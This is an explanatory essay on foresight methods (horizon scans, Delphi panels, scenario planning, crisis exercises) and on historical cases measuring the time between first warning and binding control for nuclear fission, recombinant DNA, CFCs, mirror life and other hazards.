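*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* defines horizon scanning as a systematic search for threats and opportunities that people in a field don't yet recognise well. Scanners look for weak signals, such as an odd laboratory result or a small new market. They have to agree on which issues deserve attention, but not on a probability.

Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, followed a typical procedure:

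1. Each of 27 participants submitted two to five issues, which left 70 after the organisers merged duplicates.
2. Everyone privately scored each issue from 1 to 1,000 for a mixture of plausibility, novelty and potential impact.
3. The organisers adjusted for the fact that some people give higher or more varied scores than others, and drew up a shortlist of 34.
4. Two or three participants, mostly not specialists in the topic, investigated each shortlisted issue.
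5. The group discussed the issues at a workshop and privately scored them again. After a few adjustments, the 20 best formed the final list.

Conservation scientists have run a similar scan every year since 2009. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) looked back at the 15 issues on the first list. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a small effect, and three had not emerged.

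If moderate effects count as a success, the scan's success rate was 73% (11 of 15 issues). With so few issues, the method's true success rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. The scanners also judged their own list. A fairer test would also follow the issues that a panel rejected. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026) started with 96 issues and kept 15. If the other 81 turn out to matter just as often, the scoring and discussion will not have improved the selection.

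The possible gain in lead time is large. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports that the conservation scans identified microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing against invasive species about six years before these caught the public's attention. But officials may have heard of them sooner by other routes, and Wintle and colleagues avoid claiming that scans caused later developments. The conservation scan's yearly budget is only £9,000, according to its organisers in *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Applied Ecologists Blog, 2019), so it could be worthwhile even if most of its warnings came to nothing.

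### What the bioengineering scans caught and missed

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped lead the 2017 and 2020 bioengineering scans. Each scan produced a list of 20 issues, grouped by when they were expected to become most relevant. Some of these issues have since arisen.

| Issue | Scan | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing | 2017 | Within 5 years | In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited |
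| Vaccines and therapies from plants | 2017 | 5–10 years | Canada approved a Covid-19 vaccine grown in plants in February 2022, but its maker closed soon afterwards |
| Adaptable platforms for fighting new pandemics | 2017 | More than 10 years | Regulators authorised the first messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19 in December 2020 |
| Designing proteins for a chosen function | 2020 | Within 5 years | The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to work on protein design and structure prediction |
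| Replacement organs from pigs | 2020 | More than 10 years | Surgeons put a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in January 2022 |

The table includes only issues with a clear date, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. "Relevant" is also a loose term. Transplanting one pig heart into one patient doesn't solve the organ shortage, and the scanners may still be right about when such transplants become routine.

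The clearest error of timing was about platform technologies for responding to pandemics, which mattered at least seven years sooner than Wintle and colleagues expected in 2017. They gave antibodies grown in plants and standard components for flu vaccines as examples, but not messenger RNA. They correctly predicted that such technology would matter, but were wrong about when and only partly right about how. The error was harmless because a remedy came early, but the same error about a weapon would have used up most of the expected lead time.

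Neither list mentions mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, about which scientists issued a prominent warning in December 2024.

Scans may also be better at spreading specialists' knowledge than at finding things nobody knows. On average, 69% of the 2020 participants had already heard of any given issue on the final list. To encourage less obvious suggestions, Kemp and colleagues secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative issues. Four of their nine suggestions made the final list, compared with about one expected from two average participants. This shows that the group found the suggestions persuasive, but not that they were accurate.

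Discussion also changed the ranking. Eleven of the final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 before the workshop. But 13 of the 38 participants couldn't attend, so part of the change may have come from having different voters.

A scan in this format can easily leave out systemic risks that come from the interaction of several technologies, even when participants discuss them. The organisers asked for one specific issue at a time, because vague ones tend to be well known already and are hard to act on. Workshop participants repeatedly discussed how advances in neuroscience, computing and biology reinforce one another, but this theme was too broad for the list.

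### Delphi panels

The anonymous scoring in horizon scans comes from the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed in the 1950s. McKiernan (2007) explains that RAND's researchers had tried to forecast complex problems numerically before anyone knew the laws on which to base a model. Delphi used organised expert judgement in place of such a model.

A facilitator first asks each expert which questions matter, then turns the replies into a questionnaire. The experts answer privately, for example by naming the year they expect a technology to arrive. The facilitator sends everyone the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and asks experts whose answers fall outside it to give their reasons anonymously. The experts can then revise their answers without embarrassment. After two or three rounds, when the answers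 have mostly stopped changing, the facilitator takes the median or average as the forecast. The procedure prevents a senior or talkative person from dominating, as often happens in a meeting.

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other group methods. In 12 studies, Delphi did better than averaging the opinions of people who never communicated, and in two it did worse. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. A few other comparisons were ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured methods.

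If Delphi were no better than the alternative, chance alone would produce a result at least as good as 12 to two about 0.6% of the time, and one at least as good as five to one about 11% of the time. Delphi's advantage over ordinary meetings is therefore less certain. These counts also don't measure how much more accurate Delphi was.

Most of these experiments were very unlike forecasting a catastrophe. Rowe and Wright (2001) explain in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* that researchers mostly tested students, often on questions with known answers, such as the diameter of Jupiter, and tended to send participants only the group's average. In an experiment of their own, Rowe and Wright found that people who saw others' reasons instead of averages changed their forecasts less, but that their changes were more likely to be improvements.

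Expertise seems to matter too. In a 1971 experiment, panels of computer company staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on other questions. A completely new danger may have no experts, so repeated rounds could make a panel more confident in a bad answer.

Agreement is a poor sign of accuracy because experts often share the same mistakes. If each expert's forecast has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of N forecasts has a typical error of

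σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Suppose each expert is typically wrong by ten years. The average of ten experts' estimates is typically wrong by about 3.2 years if their errors are independent, but by 7.4 years if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Asking 100 experts reduces this only to 7.1 years, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. This supports Rowe and Wright's advice to choose five to 20 people with different kinds of knowledge. A Delphi panel can reduce shared errors only if someone on it knows something the others don't and explains it.

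### Scenario planning

Scenario planners prepare for several plausible futures rather than looking for the most likely one. According to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), an organisation that plans only for the expected future risks being unprepared. In a common version, planners choose a decision and a date, list the trends they are fairly sure of, and pick the two most important uncertainties. Combining two possible outcomes of each uncertainty gives four scenarios. The planners turn these into consistent stories and check how each proposed measure would perform in all four.

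For example, a health ministry might not know whether the next pandemic disease will spread before people feel ill, or whether existing drugs will work against it. These two uncertainties produce four scenarios, and a stockpile of those drugs would be useful in only two. Protective equipment and spare hospital beds would be useful in all four, so the ministry could choose to buy them without estimating probabilities. If it couldn't afford both, it would have to consider which scenarios were more likely or more harmful.

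Complex systems are difficult to cover with four scenarios. Ten uncertainties with two outcomes each give 1,024 combinations. If the uncertainties hardly affect one another, planners can study them separately, but if they interact strongly, the most dangerous combination may not be among the four.

Scenarios may make people less overconfident. Researchers can measure overconfidence by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value of something, such as the price of oil in ten years. Over many questions, nine in ten true values should fall inside the ranges, but people usually make their ranges too narrow.

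In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker tested how scenarios affect such ranges in two experiments, and how they affect the consistency of people's beliefs in two more. He concluded that scenarios seem to work by using one bias to counter another. A detailed story feels more probable than it should, because people forget that every added detail makes it less likely. If a story requires five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, its probability is 33%. But this mistake makes people take unfamiliar futures seriously, which can widen ranges that were too narrow.

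Wider ranges show that people have become less certain, but not whether they have become more accurate. Even the evidence that scenario planning makes people less certain is weak. Phadnis (2017) found only three experiments on whether it affects managerial judgement, all with students. Two of them, including Schoemaker's, measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions. Large companies had by then used scenario planning for decades, but there was almost no experimental evidence about its effect on managers.

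### Crisis exercises and Exercise Cygnus

A crisis exercise tests the response to a danger that the organisers have already imagined. They write a scenario and tell participants about new events over several hours or days, and the participants respond as they would in their own jobs. Afterwards everyone lists what went wrong, and managers assign people to fix it. A second exercise can test whether they fixed it.

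In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local authorities and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of Britain's readiness for pandemic influenza. The scenario began in the seventh week of an outbreak in which up to half the population could fall ill and 200,000 to 400,000 people could die. The official report concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It listed 22 detailed lessons and called for, among other things, a clear plan of who would do what, emergency laws prepared in advance, research into how the public would react, and more capacity in social care and for handling the dead.

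The government set up a board to carry out the work, and lawyers drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. Much of the remaining work stopped in late 2018, when officials switched to preparing for the UK to leave the European Union without a deal. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations by June 2020.

The draft bill shows that preparation can help even when it is for the wrong disease. Officials adapted the bill for Covid-19, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after the government introduced it in March 2020. The preparation saved time on one legal measure. Social care had no similar head start, because an exercise can reveal a shortage of staff and beds, but fixing the shortage requires funding.

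Exercise Cygnus took place more than three years before Britain's first confirmed Covid-19 cases. If officials could have completed the unfinished work in two years, the margin was positive when they received the warning, and they lost it by waiting, which could have happened even with accurate predictions.

### Planning for the wrong disease

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, found that the government relied on a single strategy, written in 2011 for influenza. Officials had planned mainly to cope with a disease whose spread they considered inevitable, and had thought too little about preventing the spread. The government practically abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

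Britain's 2017 National Risk Register, an official list of threats, was right on some of the four questions about a future harm. It warned of an influenza pandemic that could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. More than 200,000 people in Britain later died of Covid-19, so the warning was about right on whether a severe pandemic could happen and how many people it might kill. The register was wrong about the mechanism, since it estimated that an outbreak of a new infectious disease other than influenza would kill no more than about 100 people.

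The mechanism determines which measures work. Britain had stocked antiviral drugs for influenza, but it had no system for tracing and testing contacts nationally and no detailed plans for mass quarantine. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, Exercise Alice had simulated a British outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, a coronavirus disease. Participants raised questions about quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment. The exercise provided a credible warning about the right family of viruses, but it had little influence on the national strategy.

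The choice of disease was only part of the problem, because Cygnus found the country unready for influenza as well. Hallett also criticised the overcomplicated system of institutions responsible for emergency planning. This supports the version of the complexity claim in which responses take longer because more bodies have to agree. But the complexity was administrative, and a virus is not a complex technology, so the case provides little evidence about technological complexity.

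Her recommendations mostly concern response. They include a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, a public report on each exercise within three months, and an action plan within six. She also wants outsiders to challenge official assumptions, which might reveal earlier that everyone is planning for the same disease.

### Preparing for technological surprise

Experts who studied the US Army also found that foresight often fails to influence decisions. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) concludes that nobody can eliminate technological surprise, but that preparations to prevent it also soften its effects. It recommends rehearsing the response to a surprise so that leaders lose less time to shock.

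The National Academies committee uses an existing list of four types of surprise, which shows that surprises have many causes other than complexity. The last column of the table adds the most obvious cause in each case.

| Type of surprise | Committee's example | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| A major breakthrough | American stealth aircraft | Novelty, and also secrecy |
| Another country's hidden progress | Britain's machine for breaking German codes | Secrecy |
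| Faster progress than expected | British radar in 1940 | Speed |
| A new use of existing technology | German tank divisions in 1940 | New combinations |

Only the last type is close to complexity, because it concerns how existing things work together. Even there, the Germans surprised France by how they organised their tanks, not by how many parts the tanks had.

The committee found no substantive evidence that the Army had connected its work on possible futures with its scientific research. Scientists couldn't easily see the results of one programme, partly because its meetings were usually classified as secret. Another programme, the Mad Scientist Initiative, published its ideas openly and brought in outsiders, but had no way to turn those ideas into research projects. An early warning gives no extra time to prevent a catastrophe if it never reaches anyone who can fund a response.

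The National Academies committee also warns against treating war games as forecasts. A game is a way to explore how people and equipment might respond to a situation its designers have chosen. Experts told the committee that traditional games suit near-term technologies, because too much is uncertain about distant ones. Exercises are therefore better for cutting response time than for gaining lead time, and planners need other methods to choose what to rehearse.

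Some of the committee's claims go further than the evidence. It says research has proven that scenario planning reduces several biases, including overconfidence, but the experiments on confidence that Phadnis found had conflicting results. Its recommendations also rest largely on briefings and expert opinion. They are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that an army that follows them is surprised less often.

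### Why foresight is rarely evaluated

Critics have long complained that organisations use foresight methods without checking whether they work. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* notes that there are few validation studies of Delphi and that these often leave out important conditions. Kemp and colleagues say that inconsistent use makes Delphi difficult to evaluate. They suggest pairing future bioengineering scans with systematic reviews of the scans' accuracy and effectiveness.

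Practitioners can reply that accuracy is the wrong standard. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to a better decision than people would have made without it. A scan could meet this standard even if most of the issues it identified never arose, but it could fail if nobody acted on it, however accurate it was. A warning that leads people to prevent a harm may even look like a mistake, because the harm doesn't happen.

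This standard is reasonable but harder to apply than a test of accuracy, because someone has to work out what the organisation would have done without the warning. Participants' opinions are not enough, since people who have spent three days on an exercise are likely to feel better prepared whether or not they are.

Experiments could answer part of the question. A government could choose half of its local authorities at random for a crisis exercise, then give every authority an unannounced drill for a different emergency a year later. It could measure how long each took to find protective equipment, open a contact-tracing centre or agree who was in charge. If the authorities that did the exercise were no faster, it had not improved their ability to respond to something new. Such a trial would take about a year, whereas judging whether horizon scanning increases lead time can take a decade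 or more.

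## Case histories: from first warning to first control

Researchers can learn how much time a warning gave by studying technologies whose warnings and controls have known dates. Four well-documented cases are nuclear fission, recombinant DNA, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and mirror life. The useful dates in each case are the first idea, the first credible warning, the first capability or harm, the first voluntary restraint, and the first binding control.

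### Nuclear fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, each could strike another atom, and the number of reactions would double at every step. About 81 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and warned the British government that it might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. By 1936 he had persuaded the government to keep the patent secret, as AI Impacts reports.

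Hardly anyone besides Szilard took the danger seriously. The historian Spencer Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought Szilard's proposed reaction unworkable, and that they were right about the versions he was then considering. In 1935 Szilard complained to a colleague that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". This is the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge described 45 years later.

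The warning became credible in early 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium, and by March teams in Paris and New York had found that the split released more neutrons. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

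Frédéric Joliot's French team refused. Joliot disliked secrecy, doubted that everyone would comply, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who published first. He had also read a mistaken American press report that the crucial result was already public. In April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

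Secrecy worked better a year later. In June 1940, as German troops overran France, the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. Physicists had already agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Later that year, German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough. Another unpublished paper described how a reactor could produce the element later named plutonium. Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that December, and the details were not published until after the war, according to Inference.

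*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises the study that Katja Grace did for MIRI on Szilard's efforts. She concluded that the secret patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military in it. The later secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Grace also found that the letter Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt prompted a government committee, but that the committee doesn't seem to have caused the Manhattan Project's later acceleration. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the more usual account, that the letter, dated 2 August 1939, eventually led to the project.

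Szilard was right that a bomb was possible and could matter in a war with Germany, and he was roughly right about its power. In 1939 most other physicists were wrong about the mechanism, and therefore about the date. They imagined a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, which they expected to take many years to build, if anyone ever could. In spring 1940 two physicists in Britain worked out that a bomb was feasible with the rare isotope uranium-235, and in the same months an American proposed the route to plutonium. The first controlled chain reaction followed in Chicago on 2 December 1942, as the Nuclear Museum records, and the first bomb test in July 1945.

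Control came much later than the bomb. An American law of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on atomic energy but didn't limit its weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago had warned the American government that such treaties would be needed. They said America could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

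### Recombinant DNA

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. If they put this DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it each time it divides. In the early 1970s Paul Berg at Stanford planned to make recombinant DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, and put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, heard of the plan in 1971 and worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg made the combined molecule in 1972 but never put it into bacteria.

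The technique became much easier in 1973, when Herbert Boyer described a method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) traces what happened next. Scientists at the meeting where Boyer spoke asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. The Academy appointed a committee under Berg, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, and everyone complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and required the scientists it funded to follow them. Companies followed them voluntarily.

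The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, but that doesn't make the warning unreasonable, since a scientist could have thought harm unlikely and still wanted precautions. Scientists still disagree about whether the people at Asilomar should have known better. The participants didn't know that DNA often moves between species in nature, which makes artificial combinations less novel than they seemed. They also overestimated one safeguard, a weakened strain of *E. coli* that proved hardier than its makers believed. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, so Asilomar isn't evidence of whether scientists could have foreseen those problems.

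Nobody knows how well the rules would have worked against a real danger. Grace gives the example of organisms that would escape about once a month without precautions and half as often with them. The precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation.

Scientists at Asilomar had little lead time, because the worrying experiments were already possible. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The moratorium made up for the short lead time by pausing the experiments while they wrote the rules. It worked partly because the field was small and its most respected members supported it, although James Watson signed the call for a moratorium and soon changed his mind. If each laboratory independently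 has a 95% chance of complying, all of them will comply about 60% of the time in a field of ten laboratories, but less than 1% of the time in a field of 100. Szilard's plan needed only a few laboratories to comply, and it failed because one refused.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) date from 1928, when chemists were looking for a safe fluid for refrigerators. They don't burn, and people can breathe them in small amounts without harm. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam as well. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability was the problem. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields life from much of that light:

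Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The warning led to some quick action. In 1975 the American company S.C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in its spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned them from most sprays. But the forecasts kept changing while scientists improved their measurements of the reactions. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual global ozone loss of about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. By 1984 the problem looked smaller than it had ten years earlier.

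In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted anything like it. The reactions Molina and Rowland had described should have removed ozone slowly, mostly about 40 kilometres up, but this loss occurred much lower and within a few weeks each spring. An American satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

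The missing part was ice. In the lower stratosphere, most chlorine ends up in two compounds that don't attack ozone, and in ordinary air these barely react with each other. During the Antarctic winter the air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form, and the two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the Cl₂, and a large amount of active chlorine attacks the ozone at once. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986. Scientists already knew about the chlorine, the clouds and the polar winter, but their models had not included the reaction on the clouds.

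Of the four questions about a future harm, Molina and Rowland correctly answered whether CFCs would destroy ozone. They had the general mechanism but not the one that produced the ozone hole, so forecasters badly misjudged when and where the first severe loss would occur. This is probably the best historical evidence that complex interactions make a catastrophe harder to predict, although the complexity was in the atmosphere rather than in the CFCs.

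Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had a complete explanation for the ozone hole. About two weeks later, scientists announced the aircraft measurements that tied the hole firmly to chlorine. A treaty against CFCs could work even if scientists had the mechanism wrong, because every plausible mechanism started with those chemicals. The treaty required countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century and let them tighten the limits as the science changed. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they moved the deadline earlier.

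The lead time depends on the harm in question. The Antarctic loss was under way by about 1980, only six years after the warning. One common CFC stays in the atmosphere for about 100 years on average, so half of it would remain 69 years after emissions stopped. Preventing the hole would therefore have required action well before anyone saw it, perhaps within a few years of Molina and Rowland's paper. There were decades to prevent a far larger global loss. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without controls and found that two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

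Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine is far more destructive to ozone than chlorine. He thought that if industry had based its chemicals on bromine instead of chlorine, there could have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew how to recognise it.

### Mirror life

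Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Louis Pasteur, who discovered this kind of handedness in 1848, already wondered about life with the opposite handedness. Chemists have since made mirror-image proteins, which may be useful as medicines because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down.

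In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against making an entire mirror bacterium. Immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria both recognise their targets largely by molecular shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape both and cause fatal infections in humans, animals and plants. It could feed on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. The group thought such an organism was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try to create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Adamala stopped her own work towards a mirror cell.

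The first credible warning about mirror life is hard to date. In 2010, *Wired* described how an escaped mirror microbe might spread because nothing could eat it, but the bioengineering horizon scans of 2017 and 2020 left mirror life out. Scientists lost 14 years if the 2010 article counts as a credible warning, but they started early if it was too speculative to count.

During 2025 scientists discussed mirror life at Asilomar, on the 50th anniversary of the original conference, and at further meetings in Paris and Manchester. Much of the disagreement was about which research to restrict. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make it much easier to produce mirror-image medicines, but would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. By the end of 2025 the meetings had led to recommendations but no international ban.

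Nobody yet knows which part of this prediction is wrong. Sceptics have suggested that mirror bacteria would find too little food, or that immune systems would recognise them. The lead time of a decade or more is also only an estimate. The simplest bacterial cell scientists have built has 473 genes, and a mirror cell would need mirror versions of most of what such genes produce, all working together. Making these takes a long time, but if one bottleneck causes most of the delay, solving it could bring sudden progress.

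### Whether the more complex cases had less time

The table dates each step and, where possible, gives the years since the first credible warning.

| | Fission | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idea | 1933 | About 1970 | 1928 | 19th century |
| First credible warning | March 1939 | 1971 | June 1974 | December 2024 |
| First capability or harm | Bomb, 1945 (6 years) | Modified bacteria, 1973 (2 years) | Antarctic loss, about 1980 (6 years) | Not yet; estimated at 10 years or more |
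| First voluntary restraint | June 1940 (1 year) | Moratorium, 1974 (3 years) | 1975 (1 year) | By 2024 |
| First binding control | Test ban, 1963 (24 years) | US funding rules, 1976 (5 years) | US spray ban, 1978 (4 years); treaty, 1987 (13 years) | None by the end of 2025 |

If the lead time ends at the first capability or harm, the response came about 18 years late for fission, 3 years late for recombinant DNA and 7 years late for the Antarctic ozone hole, counting the treaty as the response to CFCs. The delays did harm in the cases of fission and CFCs, but not recombinant DNA, because its danger wasn't real.

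More complex technologies didn't leave less time. A mirror cell has by far the most interdependent parts and the longest estimated lead time. The bomb required reactors, huge enrichment plants and precisely timed explosives, and took six years. Recombinant DNA required a few enzymes and a common bacterium, and took two years. This fits the earlier point that a long series of dependent steps gives governments more opportunities to intervene. But even if complexity had no effect, the most complex of four technologies would have a one in four chance of having the longest lead time, and the mirror cell's lead time is only a forecast.

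CFCs fit this ranking badly because they were a very simple product but came with about as much warning as the bomb. Counting from 1928, people made them for 46 years before anyone gave a credible warning, and the delay had more to do with the complexity of the atmosphere than with the product. The ozone case therefore supports the claim that complexity delays warnings only if complexity refers to the system a technology affects, rather than the number of parts in the technology.

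The lead times also depend on which event starts the count. Counting from Szilard's patent would give the bomb a lead time of 11 years instead of six. Counting from Boyer's method, which made the danger widespread, would give recombinant DNA almost no lead time. Historians chose these cases because something memorable followed. Nobody has counted the physicists of the 1930s who warned of inventions that never arrived, or the dangers that a few engineers noticed and quietly removed.

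After the warning, the outcome seems to have depended mostly on who had to agree. A small group of biologists could stop their own experiments in a few months. The few companies that made most of the world's CFCs had a reason to accept limits, because they could hope to sell the replacements. Governments that wanted nuclear weapons had no such reason, however well they understood the danger.

### Decades between warning and action

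The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) widen the sample. The first contains 14 case studies of hazards to workers, the public and the environment. In most cases across the two volumes, somebody gave an early warning and nobody acted on it in time.

| Hazard | Early warning | Control | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | A factory inspector's report, 1898 | Complete ban, 1999 | 101 years |
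| Lead in petrol | American experts, 1925 | Phase-out began in the 1970s | About 50 years |
| Mercury in Minamata Bay, Japan | Disease identified, 1956 | Factory stopped the process, 1968 | 12 years |

In 1925 experts at a one-day hearing in the United States warned that lead in petrol would damage health. An alcohol additive worked equally well and seemed cleaner, but the industry chose lead. For several decades, the industry and scientists it sponsored did most of the research. By the mid-1970s, leaded petrol was releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in the United States and a similar amount in Europe. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who discovered that lead improved petrol, also helped to invent CFCs.

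At Minamata, people fell ill after eating fish that the chemical company Chisso had contaminated with mercury. Investigators traced the disease to the factory's waste in 1956, but the government neither stopped the discharge nor banned people from eating the fish. Chisso hindered research into the cause. Doctors also wrongly believed that mercury couldn't pass through the placenta to an unborn child. Japan had officially recognised 2,273 patients by September 2011.

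These delays were almost entirely response time. A factory inspector could see that asbestos dust was harmful, and people had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. The European Environment Agency blames companies that obstructed controls, institutions that favoured the status quo, and poorly evaluated evidence. It also mentions the novelty of some hazards. In the preface to its 2013 volume, the agency says modern problems are hard to solve partly because their interdependencies are complex, but most of the health hazards in the volume are single substances. These cases mainly show how long a response can take even when the hazard is not complex.

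The 2013 volume also argues, in PreventionWeb's summary, that harm may spread before societies can understand and respond to it, because people now adopt technologies more quickly and across more countries. A list of slow responses to old hazards can't test this claim. But if a response takes 50 years, even a small increase in the speed of adoption exposes many more people before the response comes.

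Hindsight bias can affect these histories just as it can affect accident reports, and many were written by people who had worked on the hazards for years. The volumes also include five cases in which the response was quick and useful.

### How many warnings are false alarms

If most warnings were false, it would often be reasonable to ignore them. While preparing the 2001 volume, the editors asked industry representatives for cases in which a government had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist, and received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for their paper in the next volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They found 88 alleged false alarms, many of them in books that criticised regulation.

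They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least 67% confidence that the risk wasn't there. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 |
| Somebody raised an alarm, but no government acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
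| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms are an American vaccination campaign against swine flu, cancer warnings on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of maize against a crop disease that did much less damage than expected. They make up 4.5% of the 88 cases on the list, but that isn't the error rate of warnings in general. Among the 32 cases clearly judged real or false, one in eight was false. If all the unclear cases and unregulated alarms also proved unfounded, false alarms would make up 47 of the 88 cases, or 53%.

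The definition makes false alarms difficult to confirm, because researchers can rarely prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. Some of their verdicts are debatable, such as counting the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk when American regulators consider it safe. Recombinant DNA isn't on their list, though the 1976 guidelines seem to meet the definition. Still, critics of regulation had every reason to offer their best examples of false alarms, and a large share of those turned out to be real dangers.

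The swine flu case shows that responding quickly can mean acting on a false alarm. In January 1976 several soldiers at an American base caught a new strain of influenza similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Experts believed that a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. They considered stockpiling vaccine until the disease spread, but distributing it then would have taken too long. In the 1957 pandemic, Americans had received only about a quarter of the available doses before the main outbreaks began.

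President Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate everyone. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the campaign in December. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in one of every 100,000 to 200,000 recipients, which would mean 200 to 400 cases.

The decision may still have been sensible. The campaign and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $224 million, while the 1968 pandemic had cost the United States an estimated $3.9 billion. A campaign that prevented a loss of that size would have been worth the money if the chance of a pandemic was above about 6%, or about 11% if it prevented only half the loss. This calculation leaves out the distress the vaccine caused and the damage to public trust, but it shows that a government can be right to act on a warning that is probably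 false.

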